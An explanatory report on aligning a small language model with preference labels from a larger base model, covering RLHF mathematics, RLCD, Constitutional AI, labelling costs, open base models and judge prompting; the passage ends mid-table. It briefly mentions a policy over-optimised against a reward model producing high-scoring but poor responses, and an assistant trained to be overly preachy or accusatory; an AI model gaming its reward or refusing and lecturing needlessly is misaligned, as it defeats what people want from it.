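# Using a larger unaligned model to generate preference labels for aligning a smaller model

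## What preference labels are and where an unaligned model comes in

Aligning a language model means training it to answer in ways that people find helpful, honest and harmless. Developers usually use preference labels for part of this training. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and the two responses and their label form a preference pair. Training typically uses tens of thousands of these pairs.

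In the earliest systems, people supplied every label. Later, language models, often ones that developers had already aligned, took over some or all of the labelling. A base model, also called an unaligned model, can label too. "Unaligned" here means that the model has learned only to predict text, without instruction tuning or preference training, not that it is hostile. In the setup this report covers, a large base model supplies the preferences and a smaller model learns from them.

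### What a base model does with a question

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Given a question, it produces whatever might plausibly come next on a web page. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continues with George W. Bush, then rambles through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gives Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stops.

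Smaller base models can fail by being too brief. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, "What did Thomas Edison invent?" It answered "An alkaline battery." After they tuned it on simulated preferences, it wrote a long paragraph about the light bulb, the phonograph and much else, including the video camera, which Edison did not invent. Most people would clearly pick the second answer, so a response can win a comparison even when it contains an error.

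The more serious failures concern harm. In a conversation about ruining someone's reputation, unaligned LLaMA-7B suggested a tweet containing the insult. Next-token prediction doesn't discourage this, since plenty of internet text continues that way.

### From pairs of responses to a tuned model

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. A comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks.

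The standard way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually starts from a model that has had some supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, sample two responses to each, and get a label for each pair. Liu and colleagues use a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model's response is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other model's response, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change.

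Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to give any response a single number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides an ordinary language model into a backbone, which converts text into a vector, and a final matrix, which converts that vector into scores for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the matrix with a small "head" that outputs one number. In LLaMA-7B the vector has 4,096 entries, so a linear head computes a weighted sum of 4,096 features. Training normally adjusts the backbone as well as the head.

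Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{better preferred to worse} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

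$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the better response at 1.5 and the worse one at 0.5. The difference is 1, the modelled probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so a reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

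The same formula explains why wrong labels do damage. Each label pushes the two scores apart with a force of one minus the probability the reward model gives that label. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3 points, a correct label pushes with a force of only about 0.05, because there is little left to learn, while a wrong label pushes the other way with a force of about 0.95, twenty times as hard. A simulator that mislabels easy pairs is therefore much more harmful than you would expect from its error rate.

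Finally, developers tune the model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. A separate term, the KL penalty, limits how far the policy can drift over the whole run:

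$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce responses that score well but aren't good.

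Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter route. It adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs and skips the separate reward model.

### Simulator, reward model and policy

Language models can fill three roles in this process. The simulator produces the preference data, which can be the responses, the labels or both. The reward model learns from those data to score responses, and the policy is the model that people will use. The three can be copies of one model or different models.

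Yang and colleagues simulated preferences with base LLaMA-7B in one version of their experiment and base LLaMA-30B in the other. Both versions started from the same prompts, slightly over 40,000 conversations for harmlessness and a similar number for helpfulness. Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), generates each pair of responses from two opposed prompts, so no model has to judge the finished responses. Both versions used base LLaMA-7B as the policy and followed the same procedure in the later steps, which makes the study an unusually direct test of whether a larger simulator gives a better aligned small model.

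Yang and colleagues note that the 30B-to-7B version can also be viewed as distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distillation is indirect, because LLaMA-30B influences the small model only through the reward model's scores, and the small model never imitates LLaMA-30B's text. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used both a reward model and imitation. They trained the reward model on comparisons between responses from base LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and they also trained LLaMA-7B to imitate about 20,000 conversations that LLaMA-30B had written. Any improvement in their policy could have come from the reward model or from the imitation.

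The main practical argument for a large simulator is that it is needed only to generate the preference examples. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) points out that the labelling model plays no part in the reinforcement learning that follows, so even a very large one need not be prohibitively expensive. The policy runs every time somebody uses it, so a small one saves money. Labels from models are also cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs roughly a dollar or more and a label from a leading AI model costs under a cent.

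Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic data are consistent but biased. This may hold for the strong, aligned models that most developers now use as judges, but it seems to overstate the consistency of small base models. Yang and colleagues describe labels that a model assigns by comparing two responses as somewhat noisier than human labels.

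### From human labels to simulated ones

Lambert traces modern RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared the behaviour of agents playing Atari games. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 human demonstrations and 33,000 comparisons.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model, which chose between responses using a short list of written principles. The name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", or RLAIF, comes from this work. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness, and they started with an assistant that human feedback had already made helpful. Their experiment showed that a model could take over one part of the labelling,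 but it did not show how far a pipeline could get with no aligned model in it.

Several studies in 2023 came closer to that question by varying the simulator separately from the policy. Kim and colleagues, who published in May, built their comparisons from unaligned models, which they called "vanilla", to avoid both large-scale human annotation and dependence on commercial systems such as ChatGPT. They assumed that a larger model with a better prompt would usually write the better response, then filtered out pairs where this looked doubtful. Yang and colleagues compared their two simulators the same year. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, from September, measured label accuracy, the share of a model's labels that agree with human preferences. On summaries, it rose from 62.7% with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to 78.0% with the largest.

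### Why a badly behaved model can still recognise good behaviour

A base model that suggests insulting tweets by default can still distinguish a considerate answer from a cruel one. Its training text includes insults, but also replies to them, advice columns, moderators' rules and long arguments about manners. Different text tends to follow considerate and cruel answers, so the model needs some internal representation of the difference to predict what comes next. A suitable prompt or training method can draw on that representation to label preferences, even though the model's default output reflects the whole mixture.

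Bai and colleagues tested this before building their system. They assembled 438 pairs of responses, about half of them deliberately difficult, and asked pretrained models in multiple-choice form which response was more helpful, honest and harmless. Accuracy improved with model size, and larger models improved further when they reasoned step by step before answering. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

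Asking directly works much less well with smaller models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) found that Llama 3 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters were often no better than chance on questions of truthfulness, mathematical correctness and helpfulness, even with a carefully optimised prompt. But searching for a set of labels that were mutually consistent according to the same models gave results on truthfulness and mathematics that matched those from training on correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports a similar gap for everyday moral judgements. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B barely beat chance when asked directly, but it and three other base models reached at least 81% with the consistency method. The benchmark records crowdworkers' opinions, so the figure measures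 knowledge of common opinion rather than moral insight, but common opinion is most of what a preference label captures.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a bolder, theoretical argument in *Generalist Reward Models*. They prove that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function. Using it to compare two responses to the same prompt amounts to comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. The proof treats the training text as if it were written by an expert pursuing the true reward. That idealisation is reasonable for carefully chosen demonstrations but hard to justify for text scraped from the internet, where the probable reply to a rude message is often another rude message.

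Their guarantee is also weak for long responses, because its bound on the gap between the model's preferences and the true ones grows with the number of tokens. If the model's log-probabilities were off by at most 0.01 on any token, and the scaling constant were 1, the bound for a 500-token response would be 2.5. The gap can never exceed 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing in that case. The more useful part of the argument may be that asking a model "Is the answer correct?" and reading off the probability of "Yes" is a special case of the same reward. The question changes what the probability measures, from how common a response is to how people would judge it.

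An unaligned model can supply widely shared standards without much help, but a developer with unusual standards has to spell them out. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who liked any poem that mentioned the sun, then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model to pick the better of two poems. Their method matched the judge's choices no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems involved the sun.

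## Choosing the model that supplies the preferences

A developer aligning a small model can get preference labels from people, the small model itself, a larger base model, or a larger aligned model. The choice affects both the cost of labeling and the standard for a good answer that the small model learns.

| Source of labels | Cost | Whose values enter | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Roughly 1 to 10 dollars or more per label | Those of the annotators and of whoever wrote their instructions | Recruiting, training and checking annotators |
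| The policy itself | Running a small model | Those in its training text, steered by the developer's prompts | A policy that can already tell better responses from worse ones |
| A larger base model | Running a large model once over the dataset | Those in its training text, steered by the developer's prompts | Open base weights, large hardware, and prompts that work on a text predictor |
| A larger aligned model | Usually under a cent per label | Those its developer trained into it, plus the prompts | Access to the model, and terms that allow training on its outputs |

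The human price comes from *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training. He adds that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies often find that synthetic preferences work about as well. In one such study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, human raters showed no clear preference between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, for summaries or for helpful dialogue. For harmlessness, they rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels. The paper still recommends trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law, where a labeller's biases could do serious harm.

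The labeller in that study was a version of PaLM 2 that Google had instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. It was somewhere between a base model and an aligned one, so its success is only indirect evidence that base models can label preferences well.

A policy can work surprisingly well as its own labeller. In the same study, training with a labeller no larger than the policy produced summaries that people preferred to the starting model's 68% of the time. With a much larger labeller, the figure was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using a labeller much weaker than the policy is riskier. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no demonstration that AI feedback works in that case. Using a labeller larger than the policy avoids this problem, but whoever is training the largest model has no larger model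 to use.

### The case for a larger base model, and against it

The main attraction of a base model is that nobody has to align anything first. An aligned labeller gets its preferences from people or from another aligned model. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) first applied DPO directly to two small models. The 1.8-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark marked out of 10, rose by only 0.07, and the 500-million-parameter model got slightly worse. With guidance from a larger aligned teacher, their scores rose by 0.60 and 0.21 respectively. But the teacher had to be trained on preference pairs first, so a developer without such pairs can't use this method.

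Using a base model requires far less human input. For the RLCD experiments, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness, one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines. They needed no human preference labels for training. Using a base model also avoids inheriting another company's decisions about tone, politics and when to refuse, except where those decisions appear in the model's training text.

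The second advantage is that the large model runs only while it generates the preference data, which saves a lot of hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 398 billion parameters needs about 800 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, whereas LLaMA-7B needs about 14. A developer can rent large machines just for the labelling and do everything afterwards on much smaller ones. This works when the labels train a reward model or go straight into DPO, but not with direct-RLAIF, a variant in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that skips the reward model and has the labelling model score each response during reinforcement learning.

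Both advantages also apply, in part, to other choices. An aligned model also needs to label the data only once, and it is much easier to work with. When asked which of two answers is better, it will normally choose one, while a base model may continue the text with a third answer or a new question. Lambert argues that synthetic data only became dependable for post-training with models of GPT-4's class, and that developers could not trust earlier models, such as Llama 2, to write or check training data. That seems too sweeping, since base LLaMA models did supply useful preferences in 2023. But the most successful of those experiments did not ask the model to judge anything, which suggests that judging was the weak point.

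A developer who wants a good small assistant and has permission to train on the outputs of a strong aligned model will usually find that model the easier choice. A base model makes more sense if the developer lacks that permission, wants standards unlike those of existing assistants, or wants to learn how much alignment is possible without taking it from an already aligned model.

### What the labels cost

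*RLAIF vs. RLHF* contains a worked estimate from 2023. Labelling one pair of summaries took a prompt of 830 tokens, on average, and 61 tokens of written reasoning. The labeller saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models tend to favour a response for its position. GPT-4 then cost 3 US cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, which gives, in dollars:

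$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx 0.057$$

The human alternative was a commercial annotation service that charged about 11 cents per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost about 67 cents. Labeling 40,000 pairs, roughly the size of one RLCD dataset, would cost about 2,300 dollars with the model and 26,800 dollars with people.

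The estimate is a rough one. It uses GPT-4's prices although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and it leaves out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the labelling model. Prices have also moved a long way since. LLM Reference's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) AI*, a catalogue page, lists Amazon's Ergo 1.0, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, at 1 dollar per million tokens read and 3 dollars per million written. The same label now costs:

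$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 61 \times \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) \approx 0.002$$

Each label costs about a fifth of a cent, or about $81 for all 40,000 pairs. Judges now often reason at greater length, but even 1,000 tokens of reasoning per pair would raise the total to only about $306. At Lambert's prices, 40,000 human preferences would cost $40,000 to $400,000 or more.

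These prices are for a hosted model, and a developer who wants a particular base model may have to rent hardware and run it. The cost also depends on the method. RLCD has no judging step, so the only cost is writing the responses. At Ergo's prices, 40,000 pairs would cost about 72 dollars, assuming a 300-token conversation and two 200-token responses per pair. Judged pairs also need responses, but the small policy can write them cheaply.

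At costs this low, price is no longer a good reason to prefer one large model over another. It is also practical to generate the whole dataset several times with different prompts, which would have been expensive with human annotators.

### Is this only distillation?

If a small model improves after training on a large model's preferences, a sceptic can say that it has merely copied a better model. Yang and colleagues partly accept this objection, saying that their 30B-to-7B experiment can be read as a comparison of how well different methods distil. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* goes further and describes training any reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation.

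Whether training on a larger model's preference labels counts as distillation depends on the definition. Lambert notes that the word is now commonly used in a loose sense, to mean training on a stronger model's outputs. Preference labels fit that definition. In the older, technical sense, the small model learns to match the large model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry far more information than preferences do. If the policy writes both responses and the large model only picks the better one, each choice carries at most one bit, so 40,000 choices would fit in 5 kilobytes. RLCD transfers more information because the simulator also writes the responses.

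Matching probabilities token by token requires the two models to tokenize text the same way, so in practice they usually come from the same family. Training on preferences does not require this, so a developer can choose the simulator and the policy separately.

The more serious version of the objection is that plain imitation might have worked just as well. Yang and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-7B to imitate only the responses that LLaMA-30B wrote to the positive prompts. Human raters then compared the result with the RLCD model, on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. RLCD won by 5.72 to 3.28 on helpfulness but only by 4.80 to 4.20 on harmlessness. With 200 examples per comparison, the helpfulness result is convincing, but the harmlessness result is suggestive at best. So the preferences added something that imitation lacked, though how much depended on the task.

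Calling the process distillation also doesn't specify what passes from one model to the other. Some of it comes from the developer's written principles. The harmlessness experiment used 16 phrase pairs for slightly over 40,000 conversations, or about 2,500 conversations per pair. A request for a harmless response doesn't explain what would be harmful about a particular tweet or medical question, so the simulator has to fill that in from its knowledge of the world and of how people react. The simulator also passes on habits that nobody asked for, such as frequent turns of phrase, a typical response length, and opinions that were common in its training text. Some of these become faults in the small model.

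An experiment can isolate the effect of the principles by changing the phrases that express them while keeping the same simulator. Changing only the simulator shows the combined effect of its knowledge and habits, which are harder to separate because a larger model differs in both.

Developers can at least reduce the influence of habits. Yang and colleagues made their opposed prompts as similar as possible in wording, so that the responses would differ mainly in the intended quality. If both responses open with the same stock phrase, the reward model learns nothing about that phrase. Gao and colleagues get a similar effect by comparing two versions of their teacher, one from before preference training and one from after. They score each token $a$ in a context $s$ by how much that training changed its probability:

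$$A(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)}$$

A token's score is $0.69\beta$ if preference training doubled its probability and zero if training left its probability unchanged, no matter how high that probability was. The score therefore excludes tendencies the teacher had before preference training but includes any it acquired during that training.

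### Which base models are available

Several large base models have open weights in late 2026. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is the most obvious candidate for a strictly unaligned simulator. Arcee AI saved this checkpoint after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before adding any instruction data. The model has about 398 billion parameters, with about 13 billion active for any one token, so it needs a lot of memory but fairly little computation. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. Its context window of 8,192 tokens is more than long enough for the 830-token prompts in the cost estimate, but too short for comparing two very long documents. *Trinity-Large-Base*, under the same licence, is a later checkpoint from the same run, saved after 17 trillion tokens.

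The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists open base weights for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, also under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek offers base versions of V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B Base is smaller and easier to run. For models under its Open Model Agreement, NVIDIA (2026) permits commercial use and derivative works. It also claims no ownership of outputs, the most important term for someone producing training data.

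The newest open model may not be a base model. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, in October 2026. In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a finished assistant that can call tools and adjust how much it reasons, released under a modified MIT licence that restricts selling access to the hosted model.

Closed models come with stricter conditions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to develop competing models. Preference labels are outputs, so a developer who plans to sell the small model needs to find out whether the terms allow this before labelling begins.

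### How unaligned a base model now is

The label "base" no longer reveals much about a model's training data. Most so-called base models have some instruction data mixed in, according to Arcee AI's blog post *Trinity Large*. Developers can add much of it during midtraining, a stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models train at this stage on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agentic data (records of models using tools to carry out tasks). Ordinary pretraining text contains almost no such records. A checkpoint from after midtraining may therefore have been trained on far more examples of assistants at work than one from before it.

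Developers can use this stage to influence behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Super 120B Base on 300 million tokens of synthetic data about unsafe behaviour, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, to limit the misalignment that later fine-tuning on risky advice would cause. The training used only the standard next-token objective, so knowing a model's training objective is not enough to establish that it is unaligned.

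TrueBase's training data excludes instruction data but probably includes some text written by other models. Arcee AI's partner generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full 17-trillion-token run, largely by rephrasing. Only 7 trillion tokens of training came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if the run used all the synthetic text, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it. Rephrased web pages may well carry some of the style of the models that wrote them, even though they are not conversations with an assistant.

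Human writing also contributes to the assistant's character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined a direction in the internal activations of instruction-tuned models that corresponds to their assistant persona. Shifting the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the same direction made them describe themselves more like helpful kinds of people. This suggests that much of the assistant's character exists before alignment training starts, and that preference training mostly selects and strengthens it.

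This complicates any attempt to repeat the 2023 experiments with newer models. The original LLaMA models were trained mostly on text written before ChatGPT existed. If a base model from 2026 produced better preferences, the reason could be its size, its better training data, or the assistant dialogues in that data. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of size needs models of different sizes trained on the same data, with no instruction data included. A developer who only wants good labels doesn't need these controls and may prefer a model trained on assistant dialogues, because it is more likely to answer a labelling question.

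## Asking the larger model which of two responses is better

The most direct way to get preferences from a large model is to show it two finished responses and ask which is better. This produces a judged pair, a preference pair whose label comes from a model's comparison of the responses. Bai and colleagues worked out the procedure for harmlessness in 2022, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and Yang and colleagues adapted it. It works well with large instruction-tuned models. Base models are harder to use this way, and LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B did worse than chance when they judged harmlessness without examples to follow.

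### From two responses to a label

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Take a prompt and sample two responses to it, normally from the policy.
2. Put them into a multiple-choice question. Bai and colleagues' template gives the conversation and a written principle, lists the responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:".
3. Read off the probabilities that the large model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text. The model doesn't have to write anything.
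4. Divide each probability by the sum of the two, so that they add up to 1.
5. Swap the two responses, repeat steps 2 to 4, and average the two results for each response.

The last step comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Bai and colleagues' description of their method doesn't include it.

Call the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities when $y_1$ is option (A), and $P'$ its probabilities when $y_1$ is option (B). The label for $y_1$ is then:

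$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})} + \frac{P'(\text{B})}{P'(\text{A})+P'(\text{B})}\right]$$

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One response recommends blotting and the other bleach. With blotting as option (A), the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.36 and "(B)" 0.24, and the remaining 0.40 goes to other continuations. Blotting's share of the probability on the two options is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24), or 0.60. With blotting as option (B), "(A)" gets 0.12 and "(B)" gets 0.48, so blotting's share is 0.80. The average of the two shares is 0.70. Blotting gets the larger share in both orders, and its share is higher when it comes second.

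Now suppose both responses recommend blotting, in slightly different words. In the first order, "(A)" gets 0.18 and "(B)" gets 0.42, so the first response has a share of 0.30. A developer who used only this order would record a fairly clear preference for the second response. After the swap, "(A)" gets 0.21 and "(B)" gets 0.39, so the first response's share is 0.65. In both orders, the model gave a higher probability to whichever response came second. The average share is 0.475, which is close to a tie.

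Averaging over the two orders does not completely remove a position bias. Suppose the content alone would give one response a 73% share (log-odds of 1), and the bias adds or subtracts 3 from the log-odds depending on the order. The shares are then 12% and 98%, which average to 55%. The averaged label still favors the same response, but much more weakly than the content alone would.

The developer's values enter through the principle in step 2. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and drew one at random for each comparison. This gave a noticeably more robust reward model than using one principle throughout. When the trained assistant was too harsh or accusatory, they reworded some principles, for example by asking the judge to avoid choosing responses that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". This seemed to help,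 though they report it only as an impression.

### Leading a text predictor to an answer

A base model only continues text, so the developer has to write a prompt whose most natural continuation is the label. Quizzes and exam papers are common on the internet, so when a prompt lists two lettered options and ends with "The answer is:", the obvious continuation is a letter.

Even with a good ending, the model gives some probability to continuations other than "(A)" and "(B)", and step 4 discards it, which can hide a problem. If "(A)" and "(B)" together get only 2% of the probability, the model has probably not treated the text as a question, and the ratio between them may mean very little. Developers can check the combined probability on a few dozen prompts before labelling a whole dataset.

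Worked examples make the pattern clearer. Bai and colleagues placed several before every question, each with its own principle, conversation, pair of responses and answer, all in the same format. When a base model's prompt contains several questions, each answered with a single letter, the model is very likely to produce another letter. The examples also demonstrate the standard of judgement, so it can be hard to tell whether an improvement comes from that or from the clearer format.

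A developer who already has some labelled pairs can instead fine-tune the base model as a judge. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) did this with Pythia-2.8B, a small base model. The prompt ended with "The better answer is Candidate Response", and training taught the model to continue with A or B. Every pair appeared in both orders so position could not predict the answer. The judge reached 68.8% accuracy, which is respectable for its size. But this approach needs the kind of labels that a simulator is meant to replace.

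### Keeping the probability or rounding it

The procedure produces a number between 0 and 1. A developer can keep it as a soft label or round it to a binary one, which records only the winner. With a soft label $p$ for the first response, the reward model's loss becomes:

$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The loss is lowest when $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.70 therefore trains the model to score the first response 0.85 points higher, and the near-tie of 0.475 trains it to score the second 0.10 points higher. With a binary label, the near-tie would count as a definite win, and training would keep pushing the scores apart.

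The quality of soft labels depends on the accuracy of the judge's probabilities. A judge is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being better, that response is better about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested their 52-billion-parameter judge on their 438 comparisons and found it reasonably well calibrated. Soft labels also gave them much better results than binary ones, and they suspected that calibration was the reason.

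Yang and colleagues got less useful results from LLaMA-7B, whose probabilities were often so close to 0.5 that they carried almost no information. In one example, someone asks whether to thaw a turkey before deep-frying it. LLaMA-7B gave 0.496 to a response that called thawing unnecessary but advisable, and 0.503 to one that began "The turkey must be frozen", which is dangerous advice. LLaMA-30B, comparing a different pair of responses to the same question, gave 0.872 to the one that recommended thawing.

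Yang and colleagues then tried rounding LLaMA-7B's labels to binary ones, in case the reward model needed a stronger signal, though rounding can't correct a label that favors the wrong response. They compared the resulting policy with their own RLCD policy, using GPT-4 as the evaluator. On harmlessness, RLCD won 84.8% of comparisons when the other policy was trained on soft labels and 85.3% when it was trained on binary ones. On story outlines, RLCD's win rate fell from 78.5% to 71.3%, so rounding may have helped a little there.

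### Which model did the labelling in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI used a pretrained model with no preference training as its main labeller, though it is often cited as a case of an aligned model supervising another. The pretrained model compared responses from an assistant that Bai and colleagues had fine-tuned on its own revised answers, and supplied 182,831 harmlessness labels. The 135,296 helpfulness labels came from people.

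Of the 438 comparisons that motivated this choice, 221 were written for an earlier project. By 2022 the best models chose the better response in well over 90% of those, so Bai and colleagues added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle kinds of harm, including cases where an evasive answer was worse than a harmless and helpful one. On the combined set, larger pretrained models were more accurate.

For labelling with written reasoning, however, Bai and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with an assistant already trained on human feedback for helpfulness, because the assistant usually wrote better reasoning. This version of Constitutional AI therefore provides little evidence of what a base model can do by itself.

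Written reasoning also makes the model's probabilities less well calibrated. Once the model has written an argument that response (A) is kinder, it is almost certain to answer "(A)", so the probability ends up near 0 or 1 even when the comparison was close. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

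Clamping limits the gap that the reward model is trained to produce. Under the formula for the best gap, a label of 0.99 corresponds to 4.6 points, while a label of 0.60 corresponds to only 0.4. Without clamping, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses. However, clamping also turns 0.65 and 0.99 into the same label, so the reward model loses any information about which preferences were strong.

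### How much the prompt matters

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* contains the most systematic test of prompts. It compares short instructions that do little more than ask which response is better with detailed ones like those given to human annotators. It also varies the number of worked examples and whether the judge is asked to write out its reasoning before answering. The figures below give the percentage of labels that agreed with human preferences, with the largest PaLM 2 as the judge.

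| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short, one example | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Short, two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short, written reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, written reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

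Most of these differences are small. Each task had only 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, so a gap of less than a point means little. The clearest results are that examples helped with harmlessness and that eight examples hurt badly on summaries. Ten different examples were tried on summaries to check whether the original had been badly chosen, and the best only matched the score with no example. Small gains can still matter. People preferred the policy trained with the best summary prompt 59% of the time over the one trained with the plainest prompt.

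The paper compares the model's 78.0% with the 73% to 77% agreement between human annotators on the same summary dataset. This comparison somewhat favors the model because the paper kept only the summary pairs where annotators were highly confident, which are presumably easier than the average pair.

To use written reasoning, the developers had the judge write an explanation, added it to the prompt, and then read off the probabilities for "1" and "2". The explanations were sometimes wrong. In one, the judge rejected a summary for claiming that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

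Evidence is mixed on whether averaging over several explanations helps. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging 16 reduced agreement from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with larger drops when the sampling was more random. The 78.0% baseline used a single explanation generated without randomness, which may be better than a typical random one.

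These results may not carry over to a simulator that is a base model, because the PaLM 2 judges were instruction-tuned. They had already been trained to answer questions, so they had less need of examples to show them the format. A base model probably depends on examples much more. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that examples and written reasoning both significantly improved accuracy when models with no task-specific training had to tell harmful from ethical behaviour in 254 conversations.

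There is also a limit to what instructions can convey. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 317 million judgements from seven fields to compare written criteria with models trained directly on people's choices. They estimate that written criteria can capture at least 85% of shared preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing and peer review. Where preferences are hard to put into words, a longer prompt may be less useful than a simulator that has absorbed good taste from its training text.

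### Position bias shrinks with size

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* measured position bias by showing each pair of summaries to the judge in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position twice.

| Judge | Same position chosen twice | Position it usually favoured | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, in 99% of these cases | 62.7% |
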